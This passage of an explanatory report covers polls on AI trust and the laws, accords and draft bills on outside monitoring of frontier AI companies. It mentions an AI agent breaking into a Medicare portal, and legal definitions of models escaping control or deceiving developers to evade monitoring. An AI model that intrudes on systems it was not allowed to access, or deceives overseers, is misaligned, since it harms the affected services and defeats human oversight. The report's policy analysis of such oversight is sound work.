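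Americans are also unusually doubtful that their government will regulate AI responsibly. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual collection of data on AI, cites the 2025 edition of the Ipsos survey, in which only 31% of Americans trusted their government to do so. That was the lowest share of any country surveyed, compared with an average of 54% and a high of 81% in Singapore. Britain was at 39% and Canada at 40%.

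Americans were less negative in the Pew Research Center's spring 2025 survey of 25 countries: 44% trusted their government to regulate AI effectively and 47% didn't. The two surveys used different wording and different samples, so the exact level of trust is uncertain. Neither result suggests that Americans would readily trust a government supervisor's assurance that a model was safe.

Pew also asked people whether they trusted governments other than their own to regulate AI effectively. In the median country, 53% trusted the European Union, 37% the United States and 27% China. The limited trust in the United States is a problem for any plan that relies on American officials alone, because people all over the world use American models. An evaluator in Brazil or Germany might reassure people there more than a supervisor in Washington could, even if both had seen the same evidence.

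The public is less keen on regulation that protects industries from AI. In a survey by Ipsos and Google, 58% of respondents worldwide thought it more important to advance science, medicine and other fields through AI, while 41% chose protecting affected industries through regulation. Someone could oppose such protection and still want outsiders to check whether a model can help make a weapon.

### What experts think

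AI experts are far more optimistic than the public about what AI will do for people. In 2024, Pew put the same questions to 5,410 American adults and 1,013 experts, whom it found among the authors and presenters at AI conferences. Stanford HAI gives the shares who expected AI to have a positive effect over the next 20 years:

| Subject | Public | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Medical care | 44% | 84% |
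| How people do their jobs | 23% | 73% |
| The economy | 21% | 69% |
| Elections | 9% | 11% |

The experts know more about the technology, but many of them make a living from it. They may be thinking of the average effect on the economy, while a truck driver is thinking of the effect on trucking. Pew's survey is also two years old, so it can't show how the break-ins of 2026 affected either group's views.

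The Forecasting Research Institute made a newer comparison in its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which asks experts and members of the public for specific predictions. On AI's capabilities, the public agreed with the experts only 9% of the time. When they disagreed, the public expected slower progress 71% of the time. For example, the experts' median forecast was that generative AI would assist with 18% of American working hours by 2030, while the public's was 10%.

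The public is more worried about AI than the experts are but expects it to change more slowly. The case for monitoring continuously, rather than at intervals, depends heavily on how fast models improve, and the experts' forecasts support it more than the public's do. The experts' optimism is therefore a weaker argument against continuous monitoring than it might seem, since someone can expect AI to be excellent for medicine and still think a six-month-old safety review is worthless.

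### What people weren't asked

Most of these figures measure how people respond when a pollster brings up AI. A person who has never thought about human extinction will still answer when asked if it concerns them. An open question, such as what the country's biggest problem is, better shows what people were already thinking about.

Most people rank other issues above AI, even when a poll lists it as an option. In October, 21% of Americans told Navigator Research that AI should be among the top five priorities of the president and Congress, compared with 61% for inflation and the cost of living, 44% for jobs and the economy, and 41% for healthcare. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reports that AI came last of 13 issues in a September poll of 1,502 registered voters, although half of them said it was moving too fast. That poll was for a new organization founded by Alex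 Bores, a former congressional candidate whom the AI industry had opposed. The low ranking is more believable because such a sponsor would have hoped for a higher one.

However, AI is climbing the list quickly. Navigator's figure rose from 7% in December 2025 to 11% in August, 16% in September and 21% in October. The share of Americans who expect AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives was 53% in Quinnipiac's September poll, hardly changed from March. The summer's incidents may have persuaded people who already disliked AI that it was urgent, without changing many people's opinion of AI. The election campaign, in which AI became an issue, could also explain some of the rise.

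Poll questions rarely mention specific trade-offs. Quinnipiac's respondents accepted slower AI development in general, but Quinnipiac didn't ask whether they would wait an extra year for a particular cancer drug. In the same poll, 81% put safety before innovation and 69% thought it important to stay ahead of China, two goals that may conflict. AP-NORC's results suggest which matters more to the public. About eight in ten people considered human control highly important, while slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China. Most Americans therefore don't seem to share President Trump's order of priorities, though they might if a pollster told them that America was about to lose its lead.

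Many people also have no firm opinion. When a 2025 survey across all 50 states asked whether federal regulation of AI would go too far or not far enough, 41% of respondents said not far enough, 27% said too far, and about a third said they weren't sure.

Many of the 86% who supported independent safety standards in Quinnipiac's poll may be satisfied without continuous external monitoring, because a company could meet such a standard by passing one test before each release. The closest question any of these pollsters asked was about a formal review process for advanced AI models. *Bipartisan Support For Tighter AI Regulation* (NewsRadio 1040 WHO, 2026) reports that 68% of Americans supported such a process in June, but a review could also be a single event.

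A pollster could separate support for testing before release from support for permanent inspection by randomly splitting respondents into two halves. One half would read about independent inspectors who test every model before release, and the other about inspectors who work inside the company all year. Both descriptions would include the likely cost and the main objections. The Program for Public Consultation (2025) has already briefed people in roughly this way, explaining the fear of uncontrollable AI and adding that other experts disagreed. If support came to 80% in both halves, the public would want outsiders involved but would not much care whether they stayed. If it came to 80% for testing before release and 50% for permanent inspection, politicians who cite today's polls in favor of permanent inspectors would be overstating public support.

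### From public fear to policy

Widespread fear is only weak evidence that AI is dangerous. It would be strong evidence if people seldom feared harmless technologies, but they often do. Suppose you think there is a 10% chance that AI poses a serious threat to humanity. If it does, there is a 90% chance that most people will say they are worried. If it doesn't, films and headlines still make that 75% likely. After learning that most people are worried, you should put the chance of a serious threat at

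(0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.75) ≈ 12%

These numbers are invented, but the answer would change a lot only if the poll were much less predictable. Interviewing ten times as many people wouldn't help either, because they have mostly seen the same news.

Public opinion matters more when the question is how much risk to accept. Experts are better placed to estimate the chance of an accident, but they have no special authority to decide what chance other people should accept in return for better medicine or cheaper software. If most people would accept somewhat slower AI development in exchange for independent checks, that is a reason for a democracy to require them, even if people are wrong about the odds. The reason isn't decisive, because survey respondents don't have to give anything up when they answer, and a majority could also support rules that treat companies unfairly. Narayanan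 and Kapoor's objection to restricting people because of disputed fears also applies, though less strongly to an independent check than to a ban.

Distrust of AI companies' leaders is a better argument for outside monitoring, and the argument holds even if the leaders are honest. When a company truthfully announces that its new model is safe, the three-quarters of the public who distrust these leaders have little reason to believe it. The company can't fix this by publishing a longer report, but an outside monitor might, since more than twice as many people in Navigator's poll chose independent experts as chose AI companies.

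People don't dismiss everything AI leaders say, though. About half of those in the Politico poll thought that leaders who warn that AI could kill everyone sincerely believe it, while 26% thought the warnings were marketing. Readers can reasonably give a company's warnings more credit than its reassurances, because a warning usually works against the company's interests. An evaluator that depends on a company for access should likewise expect readers to take its criticism more seriously than its praise.

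People may also trust an evaluator that isn't good at the job. A famous university might reassure more people than METR does but find far fewer problems, if it had neither the access nor the engineers it needed. And distrust alone is a better argument for external oversight than for continuous oversight, because an independent test of each new model might be enough to satisfy a skeptical customer.

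## What have lawmakers and governments done?

California's main law on frontier AI requires large developers to publish how they handle the worst risks. It doesn't require any independent testing of new models, and it lets developers decide how much outsiders check. Six companies have since promised the White House that they will hire outside auditors, and Amodei wants Congress to require much more than that.

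### What the law requires

California's SB 53 was the model for New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect a year after the California law. The European Union's AI Act covers more AI models than either state law and gives officials stronger powers.

| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | European Union: AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 |
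| Who has the main duties | Developers of a model above 10^26 operations with over $500 million in yearly revenue | Much the same companies | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk," presumed above 10^25 operations |
| What outsiders see | The public sees a safety framework and a report on each new model; the state sees summaries of risks from internal use | The public sees much the same; a state office assesses the companies | The EU's AI Office can demand documents and test the model itself |
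| How often | Framework reviewed yearly, a report at each release, summaries every three months or on another reasonable schedule | A state report every year | Whenever officials ask, plus regular reports from companies that follow the EU's code |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | "Without undue delay" |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide yearly revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

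#### California and New York

In 2024, California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which would have required an independent audit every year. SB 53, the weaker bill he signed a year later, only requires large developers to describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks and to disclose, at each launch, how much outside evaluators were involved. A company could probably comply by disclosing that they weren't involved.

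The law requires large developers to send the state's emergency office summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. Because the company writes both the assessment and the summary, officials learn what it concluded but have little way to tell how thoroughly it looked for risks.

SB 53 defines reportable incidents narrowly. Loss of control of a model counts if it causes death or bodily injury. A model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring counts only if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The law defines a catastrophe as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The agent that broke into the Medicare portal injured nobody, so OpenAI probably had no duty under this law to report the break-in.

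SB 53 requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish, so it can make a voluntary promise enforceable. If Anthropic wrote METR's access into its framework and then withdrew that access, California's attorney general could seek a fine. Anthropic could change the framework first, but it would have to publish the change and its reasons within 30 days.

New York's main addition is an office in its Department of Financial Services, which already supervises banks and insurers. The office will assess large AI developers and publish a report every year. New York also requires companies to report incidents within 72 hours, a much shorter deadline than California's, although the 72 hours start only when the company determines that an incident has happened.

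California and New York already require safety frameworks and published test results, according to Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, but neither state's law requires outside evaluation. Anthropic proposed that federal law go further and require developers to use independent evaluators regularly.

#### The European Union

The AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and can ask for access to the source code. If it finds a serious risk, the Commission can make the company restrict the model or withdraw it from the European market. These powers let officials investigate when they have a reason to, but don't provide for continuous monitoring.

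Companies can show they comply with the Act by following a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, Meta refused, and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed only the chapter on safety and security. That chapter asks companies to do a full risk assessment before releasing a model, normally with independent evaluators. After release, it asks them to keep monitoring the model and to give outside evaluators free access to its most capable version, its chain of thought and a version with few safeguards. Companies are also asked to update their reports on their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions.

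The arrangement after release comes closer to continuous external monitoring than any of the other rules. But it lets outsiders test a model, not search the company's logs or question its staff. The Act also mainly covers models that a company puts on the European market. It may not cover models that a company uses only for its own work, such as the agent that broke into the Medicare portal.

The code sets its own deadlines for reporting incidents, such as five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. But companies send these reports to regulators in Europe, so in a case like the Medicare breach, Australia would still have depended on someone passing on the warning.

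The fines differ enormously. California's maximum fine for one violation equals about 40 minutes of OpenAI's 2025 revenue, whereas 3% of that revenue is $390 million. A company that broke California's law could lose far more from bad publicity than from the fine.

### What companies have promised the White House

American presidents have mostly relied on voluntary promises. In 2023, seven companies made commitments to President Biden, some of which called for third-party oversight. O'Brien and Miller noted at the time that these commitments didn't specify who would audit the companies or hold them accountable.

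President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on his first day back in office but signed his own in June 2026, according to NDTV's *Trump Signs Order Giving Government Access To AI Models Before Release*. Under the resulting framework, the government asks companies to share powerful new models before public release, CBS News reports in *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (2026). Companies can submit a model up to 30 days before release, Goryachev writes in *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary* (2026). Testing at that stage doesn't cover training or earlier internal use.

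#### The accord of September 2026

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and six companies signed on 29 September, also covers training. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI.) The companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of checks:

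1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that someone fixes the problems they reveal.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that problems get fixed.

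This structure is sensible and close to the internal audit department that Gomez and colleagues recommend. But the company itself is responsible for the steady monitoring. The outsider assesses the controls, perhaps only once a year, and doesn't necessarily watch the models.

The accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

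The September text had no dates. On 3 December, the companies agreed on deadlines with the administration's AI task force, chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. By 31 December 2026, each company will form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, each will have minimum internal standards for those controls. They also "aim to" have the board committee meet by then to review compliance, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

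An auditor who starts on 31 December may therefore have to wait a month for the standards to audit against, which the company will write itself. A company with low standards could pass its audit while a competitor with higher standards fails. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors also have no deadline for finishing.

The December deadline may change little for Anthropic and OpenAI, because both had outside evaluators at work by November and the accord allows an "evaluator" in place of an auditor. It probably matters more for the other four companies. The public would learn something from even a short audit of Nvidia or SpaceX, which have published less about their safety work.

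### The Paris Call

Six weeks after the accord, governments and companies signed a declaration in Paris. Published counts of the signers differ because the declaration is open to new ones. An early list in Anadolu Ajansı's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı* (2026) had six countries and ten companies. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine countries and nine companies, including Britain, France, Japan, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. Neither list includes the United States, China, Google or Meta.

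The signers promise a common framework for evaluating frontier models. They also agree to publish their non-sensitive findings in a standard format and to build a public collection of them. This could be the most useful part, because readers can now hardly compare one company's safety tests with another's.

The declaration gives companies a larger role in monitoring than outsiders. In it, developers recognize that their own governance must include continuous risk management and real-time monitoring of new capabilities. They commit to being able to shut a model down, even during training and internal use. But they will support independent evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk," and in line with existing arrangements. OpenAI could reasonably claim that it was already doing this when it signed.

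According to Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, the French AI safety group CeSIA complained that the declaration lacks enforcement. The complaint is fair, since the declaration has no deadlines or penalties. It might still help with incidents, because the signers want to agree on how to classify them and to warn one another quickly. With such a shared system, Services Australia might not have had to learn of its breach through an address for tip-offs.

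### Anthropic's draft bill

AI companies have also proposed laws to govern themselves. In June 2026, Anthropic (2026) published a framework for federal legislation. According to The Decoder's summary, it would require developers to release a risk report at least every six months, report serious security incidents within 15 days, and each hire at least one evaluator with no financial ties to them. A system for rating and assigning evaluators would stop companies from choosing a lenient one.

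OpenAI had published its own proposal eight days earlier. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) criticized that plan for describing preemption, in which federal law overrides state law, in much more detail than how to measure danger or who would assess it. If Congress passed such a plan as written, the state laws could disappear long before the new system worked.

On 16 October, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to congressional offices. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) sets out the main terms. Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and examine each company periodically. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage. The risk would have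 to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. BagheeraAltered's *Anthropic wrote its own AI safety bill* (2026) reports that a federal judge, rather than an agency, would decide whether to block a model.

Much depends here on how judges interpret "imminent". Suppose evaluators think there is a 5% chance that a model will help someone cause $100 billion in damage over the next two years. The expected harm is $5 billion, but a judge could easily decide that the disaster isn't imminent because it probably won't happen, and certainly not this month.

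The draft would let companies pay their evaluators as long as the payment didn't depend on the results. This rule would leave much of the problem unsolved, because in Gujarat, letting factories choose their auditors and control the fees was enough to produce false readings. Evaluators would also have to report an imminent danger within 72 hours, but that period would start only when their assessment ended. If they found the danger in the second week of an eight-week assessment, the draft would let them wait more than six weeks to report it.

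Anthropic's draft bill infuriated safety advocates. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argued that the draft could make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model. Hashim also called it much weaker than its main rival in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, sponsored by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan. Its bipartisan sponsors give the FRONTIER Act an advantage over a bill written by a company it would regulate.

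The draft also caused a dispute over preemption because it would have overridden some state laws on disclosure and incident reporting, which are the core of SB 53 and the RAISE Act. Anthropic conceded that the wording was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*.

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that the draft put the June framework into legal language because policymakers had asked to see it. He said it left out some of what Anthropic wanted, partly because some of Amodei's ideas were too new. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, was unconvinced, because a company that circulates a bill shows lawmakers what it would settle for. This seems right, since a lawmaker who wants to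 appear tough on AI companies has little reason to start from a version that is comfortable for the company that sounds most in favor of strict rules.

### Amodei's five principles

Six weeks after the leak, Amodei asked for much stronger rules. In July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had already signed a statement urging the government to help build the tools for slowing AI development, Fortune (2026) reported. In September, a letter on the website of the New York State Assembly (2026) called on the companies to negotiate a framework for pacing AI that third parties could verify.

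Amodei's September essay had proposed that companies admit embedded evaluators, that democratic governments and industry govern the pace of AI together, and that the United States coordinate with China on safety. The essay of 30 November turns this into an outline for legislation, which would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, summarizes its five principles:

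1. Companies assess the risks whenever a frontier model starts training or internal use, and disclose serious incidents.
2. The government or licensed third parties test models, with the power to block releases and internal training.
3. Outside evaluators work inside each company with access like an employee's.
4. Companies wait before using a significantly more capable model to help build the next one.
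5. Companies may not train or deploy models above certain levels of capability unless safety and security have kept up.

The first principle would close the largest gap in pre-release testing, because the duty would begin before a model is first used internally. The second goes well beyond the October draft, under which the government could only ask a judge to block a model that posed an imminent danger. The third would make METR's voluntary arrangement at Anthropic a legal requirement for every frontier AI company.

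#### The waiting period

The fourth and newest principle addresses recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help to build better models, which then help to build even better ones. Amodei suggests a legally required wait of 60 to 90 days between finishing training a model and using it for capability research. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait for itself, which still allows work on safety and security.

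When new models come every two months, a 60-day wait would keep a company's capability researchers at least one generation behind its best model. This would slow the feedback loop but not stop it. It would also give safety staff, for a time, better tools than the researchers they are trying to keep up with.

The rule would be hard to enforce without an embedded evaluator, because nobody can tell from a released model which other model helped to design it. The evaluator could check which teams used the new model during the waiting period, so the fourth principle depends heavily on the third.

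"Significantly more capable" would also need a careful definition. A company could train five models in a row, each 10% better than the last on some index, and argue that none was a significant advance, even though the fifth would be 61% better than the model the company started with (1.1^5 ≈ 1.61). Measuring each model against the last one that went through the full wait would close this loophole.

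#### State law and liability

Amodei now wants federal law to set minimum standards that states could exceed in most areas. He also wants companies that follow the law to remain open to lawsuits. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, strongly agrees with both points, but considers even Anthropic's best practices woefully inadequate for the danger.

The choice between a federal floor and a federal ceiling matters because states have moved faster than Congress. In December 2025, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but a president can't repeal them. If Congress set a ceiling, New York's new office might lose much of its purpose soon after it opened. Supporters of a ceiling usually argue that companies shouldn't have to follow fifty sets of rules, but New York has largely copied California so far, which suggests that the burden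 is smaller than that.

#### What Anthropic is doing already

Anthropic is also pausing the general release of new frontier models until its tools for detecting misuse improve, and is moving more than 100 technical staff to safety and security work. Anthropic gives something up by taking these steps, which makes them more convincing than another essay. But Amodei calls them experiments rather than permanent commitments, so Anthropic could drop them if a competitor pulled ahead.

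Amodei says the company has often given up revenue, or much of its lead, for the sake of its mission. Mowshowitz replies that it sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing and sometimes doesn't. Outsiders can't settle this by listing the sacrifices, because they rarely hear about the times a company chose the money.

Terry (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that few people outside Anthropic have welcomed the legislative proposals. Sacks, for one, attacked them as regulatory capture.

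### Should the industry write its own rules?

Karpf criticized the September essay on similar grounds, though from the opposite political direction. Karpf grants that Amodei means well, but thinks all the proposals happen to benefit Anthropic and that Amodei will revise them whenever they get in the company's way. A law that makes everyone adopt Anthropic's existing practices costs Anthropic less than it costs other companies.

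The October draft is good evidence for Karpf's theory. In June, Anthropic wanted evaluators with no financial ties to the companies and a system for assigning them. Four months later, its draft let companies pay their own evaluators. The November essay fits the theory less well. If METR is right that AI is greatly speeding up Anthropic's research, a compulsory wait could set Anthropic back more than competitors who get less help from their models. Amodei also asks for the government to have the power to stop Anthropic's own training runs, which few companies would request as a business strategy.

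Karpf's other objection is about pay. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000. If embedded evaluators earn a fifth of what the employees working beside them earn, many will eventually apply for jobs there. If they earn the same, Karpf expects the money to come from people who have invested in Anthropic. A compulsory fee on AI companies, like the fees that fund bank supervision, would avoid this dilemma. Only a government can impose such a fee, but it could fund good salaries without letting investors choose who gets them.

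Karpf compares Amodei's plan to the relationship between the energy company Enron and its auditor, Arthur Andersen. Andersen approved Enron's accounts while also earning large consulting fees from it, and both firms collapsed after Enron's fraud came to light in 2001. Congress then barred auditors from selling most consulting services to the companies they audit, though it still let those companies pay their auditors. It also created a public board that inspects audit firms, the largest of them every year, and can punish them for bad work.

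The White House accord creates no such board. In *Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026), the head of a firm that sells accredited AI assurance asks who audits the AI auditors. Desai's firm would gain from a rule requiring auditors to be accredited, but the question is a good one. By early 2027, at least six companies should have outside auditors. Without an inspector or a common standard, the public will have no easy way to tell thorough auditors from lenient ones.

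Writing a law without the companies would have its own problems, because they know things about their models that no legislator does. Karpf points to a way around this that needs no new law. Lina Khan, a former chair of the Federal Trade Commission, has argued that the agency could enforce existing rules against AI companies much more aggressively. The commission can act against a company that deceives the public about its own practices. It might be able to punish a company that falsely claimed an independent auditor was monitoring its models, even if the promise was voluntary, but this would not help against a company that promised little.

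### A global framework

National laws can't cover a model that a company trains and uses abroad. On 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop within a year a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight (Al Jazeera, 2026, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*).

A year would be very fast. President Eisenhower proposed an international atomic energy agency in December 1953, and it was established in July 1957. Its job was also easier in one respect, because inspectors can weigh uranium. Guterres can't compel anyone to take part, and neither the United States nor China even signed the Paris Call. A more modest agreement to report serious incidents might be possible in a year, and the new hotline between Washington and Beijing could be a start.

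### What the November elections changed

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and take control in January 2027. No AI law changed as a result. Bills that Congress hasn't passed before January will expire, so the sponsors of the FRONTIER Act may have to reintroduce it.

Candidates of both parties campaigned on AI, mostly on jobs, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) concluded that AI probably didn't decide many races, but that campaign groups favoring AI safety did well and the industry's groups did poorly. It described strong AI legislation as much more likely than before. Politicians may now be less afraid of the industry's campaign spending.

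President Trump can still veto a bill, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses. The accord might help, because it says that turning its measures into law may eventually make sense. Trump would find it awkward to veto a bill that required only what his own accord calls for, such as an outside auditor for every frontier company. A bill with embedded evaluators and a power to stop training would be much easier for him to veto.

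The new majority can act sooner through investigations, which don't need the president's signature. In *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), the law firm WilmerHale expects hearings and subpoenas. A committee could demand the evidence that Anthropic removed from METR's November report and read it in private. However, a hearing every few months can't replace having someone read the logs continuously.

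### Which measures are continuous and which are binding?

By early December 2026, binding measures mostly required periodic reports, while continuous access to companies by outsiders depended on voluntary arrangements or proposals not yet enacted.

| Measure | One-off, periodic or continuous | What outsiders do | Voluntary or binding |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Periodic | Read the company's reports | Binding |
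| RAISE Act | Periodic | Read reports and assess the company | Binding from 1 January 2027 |
| EU AI Act | One-off investigations when officials see a need | Demand documents and test models | Binding |
| EU code of practice | Periodic reports, with continuing access to released models | Test models before and after release | Voluntary, but a way to meet binding duties |
| Federal testing framework | One-off, before each release | Test the model | Voluntary |
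| White House accord | Continuous inside the company; no set frequency for outside audits | Assess the company's controls | Voluntary |
| Paris Call | Continuous inside the company; outside evaluation "where appropriate" | Evaluate some models | Voluntary |
| Anthropic's October draft bill | Periodic | Evaluate the company and its models | Binding if passed |
| Amodei's five principles | Continuous | Work inside the company and test models | Binding if passed; Anthropic follows parts voluntarily |
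| Guterres's global framework | Undecided | Independent oversight of some kind | Undecided |
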